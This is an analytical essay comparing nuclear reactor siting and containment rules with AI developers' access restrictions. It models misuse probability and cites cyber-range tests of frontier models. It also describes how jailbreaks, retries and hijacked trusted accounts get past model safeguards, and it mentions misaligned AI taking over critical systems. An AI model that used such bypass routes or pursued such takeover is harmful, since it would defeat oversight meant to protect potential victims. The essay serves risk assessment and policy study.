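# Can Restrictions on Access and Use Limit the Harm from AI Models, as Siting and Containment Limit Reactor Accidents?

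## How siting and containment limit the harm from a reactor accident

Siting and containment limit the harm that a nuclear reactor accident does to the public. Siting is the choice of where to build a reactor and how much empty or thinly settled land to have around it. Containment is a sealed structure around the reactor, usually made of steel or reinforced concrete, that lets only a small amount of radioactive material leak out if the fuel melts. Since 1962, regulators in the United States have used a single calculation to assess both. An applicant for a reactor licence assumes that the core has melted, works out how much radioactivity would leak from the containment, and shows that a person at the edge of the site would receive less than a fixed dose.

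Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to limit harm from something they cannot make wholly safe. A capable AI model that helps a legitimate customer find weaknesses in software can also help a criminal find them. Developers therefore restrict who may use such models, for what purposes and under what supervision. Some people hope these restrictions will cap the damage, much as containment and distance cap the damage from a reactor accident. How well the comparison holds depends on why the calculation works for reactors.

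### Three distances and two doses

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, issued the siting rule in April 1962 as Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 100). The central provision remains in force under its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as section 100.11, *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* (in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). An applicant assumes a release of fission products, the radioactive atoms left when uranium splits, then uses that release, the leak rate that tests can demonstrate for the containment, and the weather at the site to calculate three distances.

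The exclusion area is the land around the reactor that the operator controls. It must be large enough that someone standing anywhere on its boundary for the first two hours of the release would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm; 100 rem make one sievert.) The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area and has few enough residents that the authorities could reasonably expect to evacuate or shelter them. The same dose limits apply to someone who stays at its outer edge for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The population centre distance is the distance from the reactor to the nearest densely populated place with more than about 25,000 residents. It must be at least one and a third times the distance from the reactor to the outer edge of the low population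 zone, and a greater distance may be necessary near a very large city.

The 25 rem dose limit has a firmer basis than the limit of 300 rem to the thyroid. In the draft rule, which accompanied the Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961), 25 rem corresponds to a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers, which a national radiation-protection body thought they could leave out of their exposure records. The Commission could cite no such recommendation for 300 rem to the thyroid. Parillo (2019), in *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria*, calls that number "somewhat arbitrary" because the standards of the day pointed to about 150 rem. Parillo, an NRC engineer who filed the petition as an individual, also warns against reading either limit as a dose that anyone would receive. The limits are figures of merit,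 and in practice they affect how engineers design safety equipment.

### From the core to the site boundary

The thyroid dose at the boundary is a product of six factors:

dose = inventory × released fraction × leaked fraction × dilution factor × breathing rate × dose per curie

The inventory is the radioactivity in the core when the accident begins, measured in curies (one curie is 37 billion atomic decays a second). It rises with the reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces. Iodine determines the distances for all but the smallest reactors, because it escapes easily from molten fuel and the thyroid gland concentrates it.

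Multiplying the inventory by the released fraction gives the source term, which is the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material that analysts assume the accident releases. In 1961 the Commission assumed that all the noble gases, half of the halogens (the chemical family that includes iodine) and 1% of the solids would reach the air inside the reactor building. It assumed that half of that iodine would then stick to walls and equipment, leaving 25% of the core's iodine available to leak. Some commenters thought this much detail did not belong in a regulation, and the final rule instead refers applicants to a separate procedure, Technical Information Document 14844 (TID-14844) of March 1962. A note to section 100.11 describes its sample distances as "roughly reflecting current siting practices", meaning that the Commission chose a method that would not rule out sites it had already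 approved.

The source term is meant for testing a plant's safety systems, not for forecasting an accident. The NRC's draft guide *Alternative Radiological Source Terms for Evaluating Design-Basis Accidents at Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026) treats design-basis accidents as deliberately severe surrogates for this purpose. Analysts assume that most of the core melts, even though the plant has emergency cooling to prevent melting, to find out whether the containment and other safety systems are adequate. In 1995 the NRC published a more realistic source term, in which the fission products reach the containment over a couple of hours instead of all at once, but it let existing plants keep the TID-14844 version.

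For the leaked fraction, the Commission's sample calculation used 0.1% of the building's air per day, continuing until the iodine had decayed away. Operators check periodically that the real building leaks no more than its permitted rate. The analyst assumes that the containment stays intact and leaks at its allowed maximum, but critics have questioned whether the analyst is right about which air leaks. Magnuson (2020), in *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 50.67, Accident Source Term*, draws on a 2008 study by Sandia National Laboratories of boiling-water reactors. In those plants, some of the leakage passes through valves on the main steam lines, which draw from the reactor vessel. For the first two hours, the air in the vessel holds far more radioactive particles than the air in the surrounding containment, which the standard method uses. Magnuson, an emergency specialist at a nuclear operator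 who wrote as a member of the public, concludes that plants had underestimated their accident doses for over twenty-five years. The objection is a good one, because a leak rate bounds the harm only if the analyst has the right leak path. The NRC has since added guidance on modelling those valves.

Once iodine escapes the building, its dilution depends on the weather. The dilution factor is the concentration of iodine in the air at the boundary for each curie per second that escapes. The Commission computed it as 1/(π·u·σy·σz), where u is the wind speed and σy and σz measure how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically. It assumed a wind of one metre per second and unfavourable weather, in which the plume mixes slowly with the surrounding air. With those values, the concentration is inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5, so it falls to an eighth at four times the distance.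 The Commission also assumed that no iodine settled on the ground or decayed before reaching the boundary, and both assumptions raise the calculated dose to someone breathing downwind.

To convert that concentration into a radiation dose, the Commission combined breathing rate and dose per curie into one number for each isotope. One second of breathing air that contains one curie of iodine-131 per cubic metre gives the thyroid 329 rem. The same exposure to iodine-133 gives 92.3 rem, and the other three isotopes in the calculation give less.

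### One reactor, worked through

The largest reactor in the Commission's 1961 table has a thermal power of 1,500 megawatts (MW) and an exclusion distance of 0.70 mile. The steps for iodine-131 are as follows.

| Step | Factor | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 in the core | about 26,400 curies per MW | 39.6 million curies |
| Airborne in the containment | 25% | 9.9 million curies |
| Leaked in two hours | 0.1% per day, or 0.0083% | 825 curies |
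| Diluted at 0.70 mile | 0.0006 seconds per cubic metre | 0.5 curie-seconds per cubic metre |
| Inhaled | 329 rem per curie-second per cubic metre | about 163 rem |

The Commission published the leaked amount, 0.55 curies per MW, and the inventory in the top row is calculated from it by division. The other four iodine isotopes add about 134 rem, mostly from iodine-133. The total is 297 rem, just under the limit of 300, which is why the boundary is at 0.70 mile rather than half a mile.

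Because the factors multiply, changing any one of them changes the dose in the same proportion. A 3,000 MW reactor on the same site would give a dose of nearly 600 rem, and its operator would have to move the boundary out to about 1.1 miles.

If the leak were a thousand times larger, equal to all of the building's air each day, roughly a twelfth of the airborne iodine would escape in the first two hours. The dose at 0.70 mile would be about 300,000 rem, and by the same formula the distance at which it drops to 300 rem would grow from 0.70 mile to 70 miles. The real distance would be shorter because some iodine would settle out along the way. No utility could buy and fence off that much land, so the exclusion area works only because the containment holds in nearly all of the airborne iodine.

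Regulators have long acknowledged that these methods are inexact. In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that site selection "is not a precise science". Modern dose models can take several hundred inputs, and according to the 2026 draft guide, their uncertainties can be quite large even though analysts usually report a single figure. To compensate, analysts choose pessimistic inputs so that the estimate errs toward a larger dose.

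### Walls in place of miles

Early practice relied on distance alone. In 1950 the Commission's Reactor Safeguard Committee used a rule of thumb that set the exclusion radius, in miles, at one hundredth of the square root of the thermal power in kilowatts. For a 1,500 MW reactor the radius is about 12 miles. That much land is expensive and hard to find near the cities that need the electricity. During the 1950s designers began to enclose reactors in steel spheres about an inch thick, and applicants began to base their safety arguments on this containment. They submitted reports on a "maximum credible accident" in which the core melted and the containment held. According to Parillo, applicants varied widely in how much radioactivity they assumed and what dose they thought acceptable. The Commission judged each report separately until Part 100 set common assumptions.

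Under the Commission's formula, a reactor with a tighter containment building needs less distance around it. The necessary distance varies as the two-thirds power of the leak rate, so a building that leaked a tenth as much would shrink the low population zone of the 1,500 MW reactor from 13.3 miles to about 2.9. By the late 1970s some people at the NRC thought this substitution of containment for distance had gone too far. Parillo recounts that they feared almost any site could pass the dose calculation with enough engineered safety features. A task force proposed fixed distances that engineering could not reduce. The NRC eventually put the idea into a proposed rule, but received many objections and kept the dose calculation in 1996.

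I think the task force had the better reading of what distance was for — or so the Commission's own drafting history suggests.

One aim of the 1961 draft was that even an accident too severe to count as credible should not kill a catastrophic number of people. Commenters disliked the wording and the final rule omitted it, but the Commission kept the population centre distance partly because worse accidents were "conceivable, although highly improbable". The distance was meant to protect people if the containment failed, so a calculation that assumes the containment stays intact cannot measure how much of that protection a site still provides.

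### Which plants follow which rule

Section 100.11, which sets separate limits for the whole body and the thyroid, applies to testing reactors and to power reactors whose owners applied before 10 January 1997. Later applicants must meet a single limit of 25 rem "total effective dose equivalent", which weights the dose to each organ by its contribution to overall harm and adds the results. Owners of older plants may switch to the single limit if they also adopt a newer source term. The later rule is looser for iodine because, as Parillo points out, 25 rem on the combined measure can correspond to a thyroid dose well above 300 rem.

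The NRC has proposed changing both halves of Part 100 but does not appear to have finalized the changes as of early December 2026. Its proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would bring section 100.11 into line with the single 25 rem limit and sort power reactors into two tiers. A reactor would enter Tier 1, which requires a lighter site investigation, if the dose at the boundary stayed under 25 rem even if the calculation left out measures that mitigate the accident. Applicants could build in more populated areas if they justified the choice by comparing the risks and benefits to society.

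Public comment on the proposal ran until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A May timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 29 December as the date for the final rule. In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different measure, on reusing test data from government reactor projects, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order behind the overhaul. The NRC finalised Part 53, a separate framework for advanced reactors, in March 2026. It gives applicants another route to a licence and does not affect older plants.

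### Three accidents

In March 1979, about half the core of a 2,770 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, but the containment held. Millions of curies of noble gases escaped, largely through pipes that carried reactor water into a neighbouring building. The presidential commission that investigated the accident estimated that only 13 to 17 curies of iodine escaped. Most of the iodine stayed in the water and on surfaces inside the plant. The 1961 method would have assumed a release of more than 200,000 curies of iodine-131 for such an accident. The NRC estimated that the highest dose at the site boundary was under 0.1 rem.

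Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had no containment building of the Western kind. When its 3,200 MW reactor exploded in April 1986, the core lay open to the air and burned for about ten days. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses radiation exposure, estimates that 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 escaped, or about 48 million curies. This was over half of what the core held, and nearly two hundred times the release that the 1961 method calculates for an intact containment. Soviet authorities cleared a zone 30 kilometres in radius and moved about 116,000 people that year, but heavy contamination also fell in patches some 200 kilometres away. Much of the harm came by a route that the siting calculation leaves out: iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Thousands of these children later developed thyroid cancer.

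The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, had containments, but these leaked. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power for cooling, three cores melted, and heat and pressure beyond the design limits opened leaks in the containments. UNSCEAR estimates that 100 to 500 petabecquerels of iodine-131 escaped, or roughly 3 to 14 million curies, which is about 6 to 30 times the allowance for three intact containments. Japanese planners had prepared for emergencies out to 8 to 10 kilometres, but the government evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres, and weeks later extended the order to the village of Iitate, about 40 kilometres to the north-west.

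Fukushima is the more troubling case for the siting calculation, because one event disabled the cooling and then overwhelmed the containment. The calculation assumes that the core melts but the containment building stays intact, as though the two were independent. The proposed Tier 1 test responds to this problem by setting aside mitigation, because the NRC reasons that an earthquake or flood can defeat every safeguard at once.

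### Why a bound is possible at all

Even so, a containment that holds does limit the harm, in good part because the core contains a finite amount of radioactive material. A 1,500 MW core contains about 40 million curies of iodine-131 and cannot accumulate much more, because at steady power the iodine decays about as fast as fission produces it.

Radioactive decay further reduces the amount of iodine that escapes. Iodine-131 loses half of its activity every eight days. In the Commission's figures, a containment leaking 0.1% a day releases 76.4 curies per MW over the entire accident, a little over 1% of what was airborne at the start, and the rest decays inside. Iodine-134 decays so quickly that four-fifths of its total leakage occurs within the first two hours. A containment therefore has to hold for only some weeks, at least for iodine. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, which is why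 parts of the land around Chernobyl remain closed.

Radioactive material that escapes a reactor disperses without anyone having to act, so the air a mile downwind carries less iodine than the air at the fence. But a food chain can concentrate the material again, as happened with milk after the Chernobyl accident.

Finally, radioactive material such as iodine does not adapt to the containment building. Seals age and operators make mistakes, but a leak test at a known pressure still helps predict how much would leak in an accident at that pressure. People who want to misuse an AI model, by contrast, can search for weaknesses in its restrictions and tell others what they find.

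The weights of an AI model are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download its weights. Some developers instead keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model and receive its responses. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks those requests and responses and blocks any it rates as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so for a whole class of harmful behaviour.

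## How harm from an AI model reaches people, and where a restriction can interrupt it

A consequence pathway is the chain of steps by which a hazard harms people. In a reactor accident, the steps are physical. Fuel melts, iodine leaks out, the wind carries it and someone breathes it in. When someone misuses an AI model, the steps depend largely on what people decide to do. A person with a harmful aim gains access to a capable model, gets useful output from it, acts on that output, and then faces any defences the target has.

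A criminal who wants to use an AI model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom first needs an account with an AI provider or a copy of a model's weights. The model then has to produce something useful, such as a working method for exploiting a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software. Carrying out the attack also takes equipment, some skill and a willingness to risk prison. The attack may still fail if the hospital has already patched the flaw, or if its staff notice the intrusion and shut it down.

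The developer controls the access and the output, at least while the weights stay on its computers. It can refuse the account, block the request, or spot a suspicious pattern of use and close the account. It has no control over the criminal's aims and very little over the hospital's defences. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this sequence the Misuse Chain and distinguishes the AI capabilities that a misuse requires from the non-AI ones. Someone who designs a toxin with an AI model still has to obtain the ingredients, and export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict chemicals more than information about them. The chain ends with society's response, such as prosecution, which comes too late for the victim but may discourage the next attempt.

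Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the work similarly. It proposes monitoring and access restrictions to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them, and separate "societal readiness" measures to strengthen society's defences, so that severe harm stays difficult even for someone with AI help.

### Multiplying along a pathway

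A simple formula covers the whole chain:

expected harm = attempts × chance of passing every barrier × harm per success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to each type of attack over a year, adds up the results and subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same model but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of success by multiplying together the chances of passing each step, given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones.

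Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year to misuse one company's model, and each success costs a victim $1 million. The company has an identity check, a classifier and a monitoring system that closes suspicious accounts, and each lets through 1% of the attempts that reach it. If the barriers are independent, an attempt's chance of passing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The company can then expect one success per decade, for an expected harm of $100,000 a year.

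The criminals can also take a parallel route, using an open-weight model or a resold account, and 5% of attempts by this route succeed. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (1 − 0.000001) × (1 − 0.05), or 5.0001%. The company's three barriers have almost no effect on this figure. If every criminal takes the parallel route, 5,000 attacks succeed and the expected harm is $5 billion a year. Making the classifier ten times tighter would not noticeably change that total.

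The open route matters even if few people know about it. If only 1% of the attempts use it, 50 of those succeed, 500 times as many as get through the three barriers. That share may soon grow to most of the attempts, because attackers look for the easiest way in and tell each other about it. A narrow crack in a containment building, by contrast, carries only a small share of the leaking air, because the air divides among the openings according to their size.

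*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software, which they combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

The one-in-a-million figure also holds only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose one attempt in a thousand comes from a trusted customer's hijacked account, such as a security firm's. The account has passed the identity check, the company has relaxed the classifier for it, and the monitoring system doesn't flag questions about software flaws because they are normal for such a customer. Hijacking one such account gets an attacker past all three barriers, and about 100 attacks succeed each year instead of 0.1. The tsunami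 at Fukushima similarly disabled several safeguards at once.

Differences in skill have a similar effect. People who can fool an identity check are probably more capable than the average attacker, so perhaps half of them would get past the classifier, and half of those would escape the monitoring. The chance of passing all three is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, even if the classifier and the monitoring each stop 99% of ordinary attempts. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out correlation between steps and do not adjust for the attacker's skill.

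| Situation | Chance of success | Successes per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent barriers, 1% each | 0.0001% | 0.1 |
| 1% of attempts use an open route that passes 5% | 0.05% | 50 |
| 0.1% of attempts use a hijacked account that defeats all three barriers | 0.1% | 100 |
| Half of those who pass the identity check also pass each later barrier | 0.25% | 250 |
| All attempts use the open route | 5% | 5,000 |

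In the last row, the company has kept the harm from its own model very low, but the public still suffers $5 billion of damage. Whether the company's barriers have failed depends on whether one counts only the harm from its model or all the harm to the public. A reactor regulator can assess one plant at a time, because iodine that one containment holds back does not come out of another, but attackers whom one AI company turns away can go to a different supplier. The restriction still reduces harm if the other supplier's model is weaker or harder to use.

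Anterola and colleagues also work backward from a limit on harm to a limit on access, much as a reactor applicant works back from a dose limit to a distance. They estimate that to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the same model were sold through a public API. This figure is only a rough target, because the inputs are their own illustrative estimates and the $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident rather than a year. They do not claim that any existing restriction meets the target.

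OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's own refusals, in a test made up of attempts to defeat them. OpenAI has other safeguards around the model and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk, so the share that gets past everything should be lower. How much lower depends on whether the same jailbreaks also work on the other safeguards.

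### What a model can do with its safeguards off

An applicant for a reactor licence begins by assuming that the core has melted. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a test with the model's safeguards switched off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published such a test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, on 1 December 2026. It used AISI's hardest cyber range to date, a simulated company network on which models can practise attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

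Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the models to find. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. It had to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

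GPT-6.2 Astra passed AISI's hardest cyber test in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra passed it in all 11 of its runs that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten for much longer.

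Until April, no model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation that Anterola and colleagues cite.

The Zero Energy result does not show how likely the models are to succeed against a real company. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff watched for intruders. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for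 a company today.

Some of the omissions may instead have led the tests to understate the danger. Zorz notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

In a second set of tests, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model attacked real software and hardware but solved no challenges in the top category, which Irregular calls Elite. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also solved no Elite challenges.

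The low cost per run also allows more attempts. At $168 per run, $10,000 would pay for about 60, so money would hardly limit an attacker who had the model without its safeguards. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed and scale of hostile groups' operations but unlikely to change what those groups want.

### Dilution, decay, adaptation and a ceiling

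Copying does not weaken an AI model the way distance dilutes the radioactive iodine from a reactor accident. Stolen weights work as well as the originals wherever the thief takes them, and so do all further copies. A jailbreak posted on a forum is as useful to the thousandth reader as to the first, until the developer fixes the weakness.

A model's weights do not decay as radioactive iodine does, so a restriction on them has to last as long as the model remains dangerous. Meanwhile, newer models are becoming more capable. AISI tracks how long a cybersecurity task leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time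 of eight months.

Even a single model's capability is not fixed, so a regulator cannot treat it like the inventory of radioactive material in a reactor core. Anterola and colleagues report that results on The Last Ones improved by up to 59% when testers let the models process ten times as much text, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money can therefore get better results from the same model.

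Knowledge of a particular software flaw does lose its value, because a method for exploiting the flaw is much less useful once most users have installed the patch. An old model may also become less dangerous as defenders use newer ones to find and fix the weaknesses it could have found. Radioactive iodine decays whatever anyone does, but these fixes reduce the harm only if defenders work faster than attackers.

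The leak rate of an AI restriction is harder to interpret than that of a containment building because people adapt. Suppose a barrier lets through 1% of attempts and an attacker can keep trying, with a fresh approach each time. After 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company may close the account before then, but the attacker may open another or learn from someone who has already succeeded. A 1% pass rate in a test therefore applies to the people and methods tested, and a determined attacker may do much better.

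Harm per success is the hardest factor to bound. A reactor can release no more than its core contains, but there is no agreed maximum for the harm from AI misuse. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures set where legal duties begin, and the harm could go well beyond them. Anterola and colleagues hold harm per success constant in their main cyber calculations, but Murray and colleagues found that AI increased the risk partly by increasing the damage per attack. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too limited to support any threshold.

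In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare the takeover of critical systems by a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, with a meltdown at a civilian reactor. They point out that the harm in either case could exceed what the industry can pay. American law caps what a nuclear operator owes after an accident, but the cap does not limit the damage itself.

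### Defences that work somewhat like distance

The comparison with reactors is stronger than these differences suggest, because few attackers are like the most capable ones. Murray and colleagues grade attackers on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the priority operations of states with strong cyber agencies. An intelligence service can spend months getting around an identity check, but many ordinary criminals would give up or choose an easier crime. An imperfect barrier can therefore still prevent many attempts.

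How much AI changes this is uncertain. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattack, using estimates from human experts and from AI systems standing in for experts. In seven of them, the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. Neither the weakest nor the strongest attackers consistently benefited most, so restrictions may need to stop more than amateurs. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

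Restrictions can also help by causing delay. If a developer keeps a new capability from criminals for six months, defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) gives some evidence of this. By early November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in how often flaws were exploited, but the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents was a real prospect.

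Defenders may not make full use of the delay a restriction gives them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace. The delay also lasts only until an unrestricted model reaches the same level as the restricted one.

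A checkpoint late in the pathway is the closest equivalent to distance, because an attacker has to pass it whichever model provided the help. Examples include patching and DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. In the worked example, a patching campaign that halved the success rate on every route would cut the 5,000 successful attacks to 2,500, a reduction that no improvement to the company's own three barriers could achieve.

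These checkpoints vary far more than distance does, however. A mile of air dilutes iodine for everyone who lives beyond it, but one hospital may patch its systems in a day and another in a year. An attacker who can choose between targets will prefer one that does not detect the intrusion. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes an exercise in which testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gained broad control of the networks at two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

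An AI developer can help with these defences, for instance by giving security teams early access to a model, but it cannot make anyone install a patch. A reactor operator has more control, because it can keep people out of its exclusion area. An applicant for an AI licence who wanted credit for society's defences would be relying on the work of thousands of other organisations.

### What researchers have borrowed from nuclear regulation

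Researchers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history have often focused on weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons and sorted them into four areas: early control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz describes the works in the last area, which is relatively new, as "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks from nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

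These works mostly borrow procedures from nuclear regulation. Several propose a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents, and some suggest the NRC as a possible model. Others propose a system for reporting accidents and near misses, or nuclear-style liability, which makes the operator responsible and requires it to carry insurance. They generally recommend adapting the nuclear arrangements rather than copying them, partly because AI systems are hard to inspect and private companies control them.

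None of the lessons in Hatz's summary is about siting or containment. The closest is a proposal for "affirmative safety", which would require a developer to show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance. Part 100 requires the same of a reactor applicant, who can comply because every factor in the dose calculation has an accepted value or a standard method for finding one. An AI developer would need comparable figures for the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt passes every barrier, and the harm per success, but current estimates of all three are very rough.

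Hatz thinks the analogy is still useful despite such differences. Finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is a lesson, and the history also provides concepts and examples of bold proposals. One difference in the review directly affects containment. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the capability can spread in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel, and controls on computing hardware may do little to stop it.

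## Keeping the weights private and selling access

Nearly every restriction on a capable AI model depends on the developer holding the only copies of its weights. A classifier or an identity check works because each request has to pass through the developer's computers. Someone else with a copy of the weights can run the model without either.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this approach "structured access", which means letting people use a model only through a controlled interface, so that they can neither copy nor modify it. AI researchers were then debating which of their models, code and results to publish, and Shevlane thought the question too narrow. A file of weights is information that anyone can copy, but it is also a tool when run on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets a visitor into some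 rooms of a building.

### What an API lets a developer control

Through structured access, a developer aims to stop people from using its model harmfully, whether or not they intend harm. It also aims to stop them from getting around the limits on use by altering the model or building their own version.

A developer can build some limits on use into the model itself and others into the procedure for using it. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could leave medical texts out of the training data, or vet its customers and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis tool. An API makes vetting practical because the developer can see each request, apply different rules to different customers, cap the number of requests and change the rules later.

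In June 2020, OpenAI began to offer GPT-3, a text-writing model, through an API. It did this partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that an open release would help people mass-produce disinformation. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Companies needed approval to build GPT-3 into their products, and OpenAI preferred narrow products to open-ended ones. For instance, the maker of a maths tutor could begin each prompt with a few sample exchanges, including one in which the tutor declines to answer a question about politics, so that GPT-3 would respond to the student's question in the same way. OpenAI could monitor the prompts and notice if the tutor became a broader product. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google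 still sell access to their best models through APIs.

To stop customers from altering the model, the developer mainly has to keep the weights private. Without them, a customer cannot retrain the model to drop its refusals. The developer can still allow some changes by checking a customer's training examples and then running the training itself. Outside researchers could send in code that analyses the model's inner workings and get back only the results. A customer might still train a new model on the model's answers, and Shevlane suggested capping each user's queries to make this harder.

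Publishing a model with a piece missing does not give its developer the same control. Researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. The file was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Shevlane argues that there is no "sweet spot" at which people know just enough to do only beneficial things.

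### What publication gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot block dangerous requests, because the requests never reach it. It has no logs of them, so it cannot spot suspicious patterns of use or learn from attacks. It also cannot recall the model. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* links the inability to recall a model to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects may be irreversible by the time they are clear. A developer that provides access through an API can withdraw the model or narrow what it does if it discovers serious harm.

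A published model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI's testers got past the refusals without reversing the training, by trying again a few times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, allowed help with developing software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those on the American models it used for comparison.

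Publishing the weights therefore raises the leak rate to nearly 100% for anyone with the hardware and some skill, and no later fix can lower it. Sharing copies with a few selected people can have the same result. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly online.

Keeping the weights private delays the spread of a capability but does not prevent it. An outsider can steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, or develop an equally capable model and publish that.

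### Stealing the weights

A thief who steals the weights gets the original model without any of the safeguards the developer runs around it. How well a developer must guard the weights depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, proposes five levels of security to match five levels of attacker, on a scale like the one Murray and colleagues use.

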